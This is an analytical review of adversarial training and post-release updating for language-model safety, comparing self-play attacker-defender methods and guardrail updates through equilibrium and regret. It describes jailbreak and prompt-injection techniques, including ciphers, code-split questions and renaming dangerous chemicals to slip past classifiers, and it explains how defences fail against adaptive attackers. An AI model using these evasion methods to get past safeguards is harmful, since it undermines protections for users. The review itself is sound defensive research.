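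A chat model can refuse any prompt, so it is reasonable to assume that a safe answer always exists. But a model that refuses everything also answers every prompt safely, so the theorem guarantees little about usefulness.

The attacker must also be able to send any prompt. In practice, it is a fairly small language model that rewrites the requests it receives, and training penalizes it for drifting too far from its starting model. If it can't write a certain kind of jailbreak, training gives the defender no incentive to resist that kind. The two could reach an equilibrium that protects users only from attacks this attacker can write.

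In the theorem, "safe" means that the classifier gives an answer a score of at least zero. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the equilibrium defender may give such answers without penalty. Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains came from exploiting the quirks of one classifier. They trained a model with a different classifier, evaluated it with the original one, and found further improvement on 8 of 11 safety measures. This makes it unlikely that the gains are an artefact, though both classifiers could miss the same kinds of harm.

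The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but chat models usually draw their answers at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem then guarantees safety only in expectation. That guarantee can be weak. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which a refusal is the best possible answer, so the equilibrium score is 0. On some other prompt, the defender gives an excellent answer (score 1) half the time and a dangerous one (score −1) the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, since its average score is also 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer, since the attacker never sends it.

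Wen and colleagues avoid this by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer, then all the defender's answers at such an equilibrium are safe. The proof is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion, because a defender that gives the best possible answer to every prompt is safe whatever the attacker does. The attacker only helps to find prompts worth training on.

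The last premise is that training converges, which Liu and colleagues state their theorem doesn't guarantee. Learning in zero-sum games often cycles. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender also share all their parameters, so an update that improves the attacker changes the defender too.

### Two models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues train separate attacker and defender models (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Meta, 2025; ICML 2026). They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

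The AdvGame method updates both the attacker and the defender at every step. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two answers to each. A judge model then picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them consistently. If the original request was harmless, the judge prefers the answer that complies more helpfully. If it was harmful, the judge prefers the answer that better deflects it by offering safe information on a related subject.

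The judge compares the attacker's two prompts by the defender's better answer to each. The winning prompt is the one that does more to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. A further check rejects prompts that change the meaning of the original request. The judge receives the original request and the answer but not the attack, so the attacker has less opportunity to manipulate the judge.

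Paulus and colleagues argue that this game should not be zero-sum. The following table simplifies their reasoning, with invented scores for three answers to a harmful request:

| Answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score if the game is zero-sum | Attacker's score in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and useful alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

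In the zero-sum version, the attacker gains as much from making the defender produce gibberish as from obtaining harmful instructions. Since gibberish is easier to provoke, the attacker would learn to provoke it, and the defender would get little training against real jailbreaks.

This is a good objection to reversing the preferences of AdvGame's own judge. It applies less to Self-RedTeam, which rewards the attacker separately for harmful answers. If both parts of the reward have size 1 and the classifier treats gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker gets 2 for harmful instructions, 0 for gibberish and −2 for a refusal. So a zero-sum game can still direct the attacker towards real harm, as long as the defender's score distinguishes harmful answers from useless ones.

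Without the zero-sum assumption, the usual argument for worst-case security no longer applies. Paulus and colleagues derive an equilibrium in a different way. The best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the defender can solve a separate problem for each prompt. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, each problem has exactly one solution, and the attacker then has one best reply. The argument requires that the defender can set its answer to each prompt independently, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving one answer may make another worse.

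The penalty also keeps the equilibrium defender from being perfectly safe. At equilibrium, the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

(probability of y under the original model) × e^(R/β),

where R is the reward for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper uses β = 0.1 and a standard model in which the judge's preference depends on the difference in reward between two answers. If the judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one with probability p, training therefore divides the odds of the harmful answer by (p/(1 − p))^10. For p = 0.9, that is a factor of about 3.5 billion. For p = 0.6, it is only about 58, so if the original model was equally likely to give either answer, it would still give the harmful one 1.7 per cent of the time. If p is below one half, training makes the harmful answer more common.

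### How much safer the trained models are

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with its safety training removed. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The share of disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection that drew a harmful answer fell from 86 to 49 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 68 to 21 per cent for the ordinary Llama model.

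Any safety training would have produced part of this improvement. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, mixing the same ordinary conversations into both. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 37 per cent of the time after self-play and 51 per cent after training on fixed attacks. On another set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, the success rate was about 10 per cent with either method.

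The conversations helped keep the model useful. When trained with them, the 14-billion-parameter model won 38 per cent of comparisons with a stronger model on a test of following instructions, slightly more than before training. Without them, it won 21 per cent but was safer, with an attack success rate of 27 per cent on WildJailbreak.

Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam and AdvGame side by side. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the DPO-MD version of AdvGame. PAIR, TAP and GCG are established automated attacks that adjust their prompts to the model under attack.

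| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared WildJailbreak prompts that succeed | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Harmful goals achieved by PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Harmful goals achieved by TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Harmful goals achieved by GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmful goals achieved by AdvGame's attacker in ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
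| Score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, but slightly worse against GCG, which produces unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker's prompts close to ordinary language, and they suggest using a separate filter to catch unreadable ones. These results are what one would expect from an equilibrium with a limited attacker, where the defender learns to resist the attacks it faces.

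AdvGame degraded the Llama model more. The share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent, though the trained model did better than the original on another test of unnecessary refusals. Self-RedTeam reached 72.8 per cent on the first test when Paulus and colleagues ran its public code, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for their own model. The two groups used different judges, and the results of such training may also vary considerably between runs.

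### How close training comes to equilibrium

Neither group uses the Nash gap to judge its training. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's answers to its own attacker became harmless nearly 100 per cent of the time, which they take as a sign that training is approaching the safe region. Paulus and colleagues rely on reward curves and benchmarks. But a defender can have a high success rate against its current attacker either because the defender is strong or because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

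The safety theorem provides a stricter test. If a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, then a single prompt that reliably obtains a harmful answer proves that the defender is not at equilibrium. PAIR's prompts are single readable messages, like those the attacker in Self-RedTeam writes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, they achieved 18.5 per cent of harmful goals against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 30.5 per cent. If the training classifier would also have marked some of those answers as harmful, the model had not reached the theorem's equilibrium.

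It wasn't close to equilibrium by the Nash gap either. With the theorem's scores and no bonus for variety, the attacker could switch to a prompt that always works and hold the score to −1, while the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything. The gap is therefore at least 1 and at most 2. It would be just as large if only one prompt in a billion worked, because the attacker needs only one. A falling average attack success rate on a benchmark is good for users, but it indicates little about the distance to this equilibrium.

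Wen and colleagues come closer to checking for convergence. They saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training and tested them against one another on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved at first, the defenders then caught up, and further progress became increasingly hard for later attackers. They conclude that the game gradually reaches an equilibrium. This test can reveal some cycles, but all its attackers come from the same training run, so they may share limitations.

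Outside attackers had more success. Five automated methods achieved between 11 and 55 per cent of the harmful goals against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MAGIC. A multi-turn conversational method achieved 85 per cent when allowed ten approaches per goal, compared with 95 per cent before training. Its individual prompts succeeded 43 per cent of the time, so retrying roughly doubled its success rate.

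### Does the attacker need to learn?

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender and updates them in turn. The attacker is first trained on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. On one set of disguised harmful prompts, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for Self-RedTeam.

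Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a frozen copy of this attacker, to see what the attacker's learning contributes. The results are less favourable to the equilibrium idea than their headline figures:

| | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak prompts that succeed | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Wins on a test of following instructions | 23.5% | 33.2% |

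Here the learning attacker made the defender more useful but not safer. Paulus and colleagues found that a learning attacker did make the defender safer when they compared AdvGame with a version whose attacker learned only to use the right format. Their frozen attacker was much weaker than MAGIC's, which may explain the difference. A good attacker seems to help, but the evidence that it must keep learning throughout training is mixed.

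A learning attacker can also become repetitive. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. Co-training doesn't always prevent this. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) alternated between training attackers and defenders with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that MAGIC also uses. Their defenders became competitive with earlier ones, but the attacks grew steadily less varied, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem. The defender may be unprepared for attacks that its opponent has stopped using.

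*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defenders, with about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The work is mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack when it trained against a single defender. Training against several taught it to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others.

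In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. This suggests that the attackers were accumulating skills instead of cycling through the same strategies, though it doesn't show that either side was near an equilibrium.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios that were not part of this training, fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that human testers wrote for a 2025 competition. It did less well on attacks that the researchers selected for their strength or drew from unfamiliar types of task, resisting between just over 50 and 89 per cent, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".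 GPT-Red has had less practice with jailbreaks and long conversations than with prompt injection, so these results are weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks.

GPT-Red could test attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but its training had used only models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better.

### Attackers from outside the game

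*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers that adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing the majority of them had reported rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

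Three of the 12 defences involved training a model on attacks. Their developers produced these with fixed rules and optimisation procedures, not with an opponent that learned alongside the defender. So the finding doesn't directly refute Self-RedTeam or AdvGame, and training against a learning attacker is a reasonable response to the weakness it exposed.

Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run a general-purpose attack from earlier work without adapting it to the defence. Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame with PAIR, TAP and GCG at their default settings. These attacks do respond to the target model, but nobody redesigned them to defeat AdvGame. The attacks' success rates of 7 to 25 per cent are therefore better read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

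The objection has limits too, because Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A defence that forces every attacker to use days of computing time may still be worthwhile against people who would give up after an hour, but it offers no worst-case guarantee.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost

With language models, it is hard to tell whether a defender fails because the judge is wrong, because the attacker is limited or because training hasn't converged. The board game Go is zero-sum, and it rules out the first two causes because the rules decide who has won and each player can make any legal move. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned to play far better than any human mainly by playing against itself.

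If the players draw lots for who moves first, a player at equilibrium wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo's win rate was therefore at least 47 percentage points below what an equilibrium player would achieve against the same opponents.

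These opponents were weak enough for amateurs to beat. They beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged, in particular ones where it evaluated a ring-shaped group of its stones as safe when the group was in danger. The method also worked against other strong programs without further training, and a human expert could learn to use it. Self-play hadn't corrected the error, probably because a program with this error seldom threatens such groups in games against itself. A language model that plays both attacker and defender could have the same problem.

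*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses for the Go program KataGo: training it on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, alternating between training new attackers and retraining the defender against them, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defenders resisted known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained specifically against it. Most of the new opponents that won reliably used variations on the same ring-shaped pattern.

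The defenders had thus learned to resist particular versions of an attack but not the attack in general, even in a game with perfect feedback and fixed rules. Language model developers could likewise train several new attackers against the finished defender, and the attackers' success would give a lower bound on the defender's distance from equilibrium.

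## Updating a defence after release

Once a model is public, new attackers reach it every day, and the provider can change the defence in response. This is the closest practical equivalent to online learning. Providers often update a guardrail, a smaller classifier that screens requests and answers, because retraining the main model is slower and more expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

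The main studies of post-release updates report detection rates or attack success rates. They don't prove regret bounds or measure regret, but some of their tables contain enough data to calculate part of it.

### How deployment differs from the theory

| | In the theory | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Round | One attack | The time between two updates, with many attacks and far more harmless requests |
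| Alternatives | A list of models fixed in advance | Every guardrail the provider could have trained |
| Feedback | The loss of every model on every attack | The attacks that somebody notices, which the provider can replay |
| Delay | None | Hours or weeks to make a repair, plus an unknown time before anyone notices the attack |

A provider can't run Hedge over every setting of a neural network's weights. Providers instead tend to retrain on all the attacks found so far. This amounts to looking for the guardrail that performs best in total against those attacks, but it has no general regret guarantee.

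According to *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), a delay in feedback multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the data, but only adds to it when the data are random. If the result of each attack arrives only after the next 99 attacks, the defender can run 100 copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. With 10 models and 10,000 attacks, each copy faces 100 attacks and may allow about 10.7 extra breaches. The bound on the total is then about 1,073, compared with 107 when feedback is immediate.

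### Learning from a few examples

A provider that wants to respond to new jailbreaks within hours has to generalise from a handful of examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this with six jailbreaking strategies. The benchmark provides the defence with one or more successful examples of each strategy, then tests it on new attacks of the same kind and on variants, such as requests in Morse code when the examples used a Caesar cipher.

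The best method tested asks a language model to write 1,000 imitations of the observed examples for each attack strategy, then trains an input classifier to block them. With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtained a harmful answer) fell by 99.6 per cent for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for the variants. The average success rate after training was about 1.3 per cent with the imitations and 12 per cent without them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

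This evaluation uses a prepared set of attack strategies to compare the defence before and after an update. It doesn't show what an attacker who had studied the update would do, and Peng and colleagues warn that such an attacker might find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. They write that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause great harm.

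Later systems automate more of the work. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to the collections its guardrail uses. It can learn from attacks on other companies' models, but only after somebody has published them. *DARWIN* (2026) develops a guardrail alongside an evolving attacker.

### Two months of updates at Sangfor

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that has updated a commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, belongs to Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen. An update works as follows:

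1. Security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 similar requests and conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless (five hours).
3. The system checks these, keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and keeps some of the rest (three hours).
4. It retrains the guardrail from its base model on everything kept so far (six hours).
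5. It releases the result if the guardrail does well enough on the new threat and hasn't become much worse on earlier ones.

An update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs another stage of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and left the staff one, an attack in a language with little training data.

Step 3 keeps some easy examples because when Ming and colleagues trained the guardrail only on hard ones, its F1 score on requests for help with gambling was 90.1 instead of 98.6. F1 combines the share of harmful requests that the guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

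They also publish the score of every version on six of the threats. For each of these threats, the following table shows the scores of the version in use when the threat appeared, the first version trained on it, and the final version.

| Threat, in order of appearance | Version in use | First version trained on it | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
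| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Average | 63.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |

The final version is the same network with different weights, so it is a fair comparison in hindsight. On average, it would have scored 34 points higher on each new threat than the version in use at the time. If the loss is 100 minus the score, this gap is the external regret that Sangfor incurred before each repair. After the repair, the regret on that threat was close to zero.

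Without any updates, the original guardrail would have averaged 58.3. So the earlier repairs improved the score on the next new threat by only about 6 points, and almost all their benefit was against threats Sangfor had already seen.

These figures overstate the regret over all traffic, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the defence. The calculation is also only approximate, because an F1 score isn't an average of losses on single requests. Since the test requests were the same for every version, the table can't show how attackers would have reacted to the final version.

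The regret comes from the time spent on repairs. If the 14 repairs never overlapped, Sangfor spent between 224 and 336 hours on them, or 15 to 23 per cent of the two months. At the old speed, they would have taken 38 to 86 per cent. Faster repairs reduce the regret, but if new threats keep appearing at the same rate and repairs keep taking as long, the average regret never falls to zero, so the provider doesn't have "no regret" in the formal sense, however good each repair is.

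### Attacks that nobody notices

Sangfor's 16 hours begin when staff look into a threat, which may have been in use for much longer. A regret bound assumes that the defender learns its loss on every attack. If some successful attacks go unnoticed, a procedure can have low regret on the recorded losses but high regret on the actual ones.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 attacks a day and can choose between two guardrails. Half the attacks are of a kind that the provider recognises afterwards. The table shows how many attacks each guardrail lets through.

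| | Recognisable attacks | Other attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Guardrail 2 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The provider's records contain only the first column, so a no-regret procedure will settle on Guardrail 2. The procedure's regret is zero on those records but is really 100 breaches a day, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations would help if reviewers could recognise the other attacks, though a small sample would still miss most of them.

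Piet and colleagues studied a jailbreak detector that has to label its own training data. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated between February and December 2023. For most of the jailbreaks, they used votes on a website where users shared them to estimate how often people used each one. They trained the detector on correctly labelled data from the first month, then retrained it every week on new requests that it had labelled itself.

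At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks. A detector retrained on data it had labelled itself caught 99.7 per cent, the same as one retrained on correct labels. All three faced the same attacks, so these figures can be used to bound external regret. Per 1,000 jailbreaks, the fixed detector missed 42 and the self-trained one missed 3. Since no detector can miss fewer than zero, the self-trained detector's external regret is at most 3 missed jailbreaks per 1,000, whatever the alternative.

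This is a very good result, but it depends on attackers who change slowly and don't react to the detector. Piet and colleagues assume the attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, so nobody can calculate policy regret from their data.

Self-training also needs enough correct labels at the start. With only one week of them, the self-trained detector caught 97.5 per cent of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The detector that was never retrained caught 98.0 per cent, and the one retrained weekly on correct labels caught 99.8 per cent. A self-trained detector that misses a jailbreak labels it harmless and then trains on that label, which can reinforce the mistake.

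New attacks are a bigger problem. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods that were not in their data, AutoDAN and GCG. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10 per cent for AutoDAN and 14 per cent for GCG. They therefore built a second monitor that starts from harmful answers. It separates the jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. This monitor caught 51 per cent for AutoDAN and 79 per cent for GCG. It still misses any attack whose answer is not flagged as harmful by the classifier that checks answers.

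Other systems look for unusual requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that keeps up with new jailbreaks by updating itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. When Ming and colleagues used it as a baseline, it never updated on false claims about territory or misinformation about physical harm, because both read like ordinary text. Its F1 score on the false territorial claims was only 18.8. Sangfor's system also looks for conversations whose meaning is far from its training data, but it alerts staff only once it has found a cluster of at least 30.

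*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) instead uses a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong. Correcting the doubtful decisions caught up to 81 per cent of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The same estimates can be used to detect a change in the traffic without new labels. This should reduce unnoticed failures, though an attack that both the classifier and the estimator miss would still get through.

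### A defence that updates during an attack

Many automated attackers try one prompt after another until one works. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, October 2025) proposes a defence that learns from the failed attempts. A small language model rewrites every prompt before the main model sees it. The rewriter first learns to turn disguised requests back into plain ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the main model answers harmless requests well and refuses harmful ones.

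After deployment, the rewriter continues to learn:

1. If the main model's answer contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful.
2. It rewards the rewriter for bringing the answer closer to a standard refusal, and penalises it for moving far from its original weights.
3. It mixes in old training examples, both harmful and harmless, so that the rewriter doesn't forget them.
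4. It shrinks the part of each update that points in the same direction as earlier updates to 1 per cent of its size. Otherwise, a long series of similar prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the updating rewriter against PAIR, TAP and three other attackers. I-GCG uses the model's gradients to search for effective strings, AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and LLMStinger trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the percentages of harmful requests that got a harmful answer with no defence, with a fixed rewriter and with the updating rewriter. The classifier Llama Guard judged whether answers were harmful.

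| Attacker | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 (13B) | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | cannot be used | 84 / 48 / 33 | 92 / 56 / 30 |
| AutoDAN | 67 / 40 / 23 | 82 / 55 / 38 | 91 / 51 / 33 |
| PAIR | 69 / 43 / 30 | 88 / 58 / 32 | 98 / 61 / 31 |
| TAP | 62 / 41 / 24 | 78 / 50 / 35 | 91 / 45 / 32 |
| LLMStinger | 73 / 47 / 33 | 90 / 57 / 37 | 99 / 62 / 36 |

On Llama 3, the updates lowered the attack success rate by about 23 points on average. Without step 4, which limits repeated updates, the rate was 10.9 points higher, so nearly half the benefit depends on that step. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original weights raised the rate by 1.9 points, and removing the old examples raised it by 1.1.

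For harmless requests, Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. With the updating rewriter, perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini, from 7.2 to 6.3 for OLMo 2 and from 7.4 to 7.0 for Llama 3. With the fixed rewriter, it was a further 0.2 lower for each model. Perplexity doesn't directly measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, the more obvious danger for a defence that trains itself to refuse.

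The paper doesn't measure regret, despite its title, but its table compares defences in the same way that policy regret does. The attackers worked on each defence separately, so each was tested on the attacks it provoked. Against PAIR on Llama 3, the updating rewriter's policy regret relative to the fixed one is −0.30 per harmful request. A harder comparison would freeze the rewriter's final weights and attack that version from the beginning. If the frozen rewriter did just as well, the defence would have benefited from the extra training rather than from continuing to adapt.

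The feedback is also the reverse of what the theory assumes. The defence updates on attempts that the model refused, which incurred no loss, and not on those that succeeded. This works against attackers who fail many times with similar prompts before they succeed, but an attacker who starts with a working jailbreak produces no refused attempts to update on.

### Redesigning the classifiers at Anthropic

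Sometimes a provider has to change the kind of defence it uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the classifiers that block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Testers found that they could hide pieces of a question throughout a computer program and have the model reassemble it. They could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals by the names of harmless things, such as food flavourings.

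More training examples would probably not have solved the second problem, because the output classifier did not receive the instructions that explained the names. The old classifier could have had low regret and still failed, because every alternative in the comparison shared this weakness. Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. Anthropic then reduced the computing cost by using a simple classifier to screen all traffic and a larger one to examine only suspicious conversations.

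The table shows how many serious weaknesses testers found in each system. A weakness counts as serious if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Testers' queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
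| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system, which Anthropic tried out on real traffic in December 2025, also needs only 3.5 per cent of the earlier system's computing power. Testers attacked each system separately, so the comparison includes their reactions to the defence, as policy regret requires. The last improvement could easily be due to chance, because at the two-stage system's rate testers would have found about 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and they found one. The test questions and payments also changed during testing. Experts outside the main testing programme found jailbreaks for the two-stage system that worked across most questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

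### Equal on old attacks, unequal on new ones

A provider can easily replay old attacks when choosing its next update, but the results may be misleading. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) compared several fixed defences that need no training. It tested each one on 300 prepared prompts, then against an attacking model that could make up to ten attempts at each of the same 300 harmful goals.

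The self-reminder defence adds a note about safety after the user's message. Spotlighting marks the message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The layered defence combines both, has the model reread its answer in a new context, and replaces any answer that seems harmful with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved.

| | Qwen, prepared prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, prepared prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
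|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The layered defence did best throughout, but the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama.

The self-reminder and spotlighting illustrate the difference between external and policy regret. Suppose a provider uses spotlighting on Llama. If attackers use the prepared prompts, the provider has no external regret relative to the self-reminder, which would have done one point worse, so replaying those prompts would give the provider no reason to switch. But when each defence faces attacks made in response to it, spotlighting does 15 points worse than the self-reminder, so the provider's policy regret is 0.15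 per goal.

In the refusal example, Model B did better because its uniform refusals gave attackers little information. Bayoumi and colleagues hid a model's replies from an attacker to test how much it learned from them. Against the layered defence on Qwen, the attacker achieved 48 of 100 sampled goals when it could read the replies and 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could be due to chance. The prepared prompts had succeeded on only 11, so most of the attacker's advantage over them came from trying again. This suggests that less informative refusals wouldn't help much. But the attacker was a model with only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable one might learn more from a detailed explanation.

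## Which criterion suits a deployed model

Which criterion a developer should use depends on how much attackers can see, how quickly the provider can respond, how many failures it notices and whether it can undo them. Each criterion has a reasonable argument for it, and both arguments start from premises that are often true of language models.

### The argument for equilibrium

1. Attackers can study a released model, and they change their attacks in response to it.
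2. The developer can't change the defence quickly after release.
3. A defence that the developer can't change quickly should need no change once attackers have reacted.
4. So the developer should release a model that is a best response to the attacks it induces.

Premise 3 is the problem. A developer who can't retrain gains nothing from knowing that retraining wouldn't help. The developer needs the model that allows the least harm after attackers have reacted, and that model may fail the equilibrium condition. In the refusal example, Model A meets the condition but has twice the loss of Model B.

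Sometimes no fixed choice is an equilibrium. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender with two routes to guard and one perfect sensor. The defender gains 1 for each attack it detects and loses 1 for each it misses. The attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack and loses 1 from a detected one. If the attacker can see the sensor, it uses only the unmonitored route, and the defender loses 1. The defender would then prefer to have the sensor on that route, but moving it would just redirect the attacker, so both placements are equally good and neither is an equilibrium.

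One advantage of the equilibrium condition is that a company can check it with data from its own deployment, whereas the lowest-loss choice depends on predicting how attackers will react. A company that releases Model B, for example, is betting that attackers won't learn refined attacks elsewhere. But deployment data arrive too late for a developer who can't change the model after release. Under either criterion, that developer has to pay people to attack the candidates before release. If they attack each candidate separately, the developer can compare the resulting losses directly, as policy regret does. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support the lowest-loss choice. If attackers always do the most damage they can, any model that meets the equilibrium condition is also a lowest-loss choice, but the sensor example shows that such a model may not exist.

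### The argument for no regret

1. Nobody can model attackers' behaviour in advance.
2. The provider notices failures and can repair them.
3. A provider that can't predict attacks but can learn from them should keep adapting, and should do nearly as well over time as any alternative defence.
4. So the provider should use a procedure with no external regret.

Step 4 doesn't follow, because external regret is calculated for alternative defences using only the attacks that occurred. A provider with no external regret could keep using spotlighting on Llama indefinitely, even though Bayoumi and colleagues found that the self-reminder worked much better once attackers could respond to each defence.

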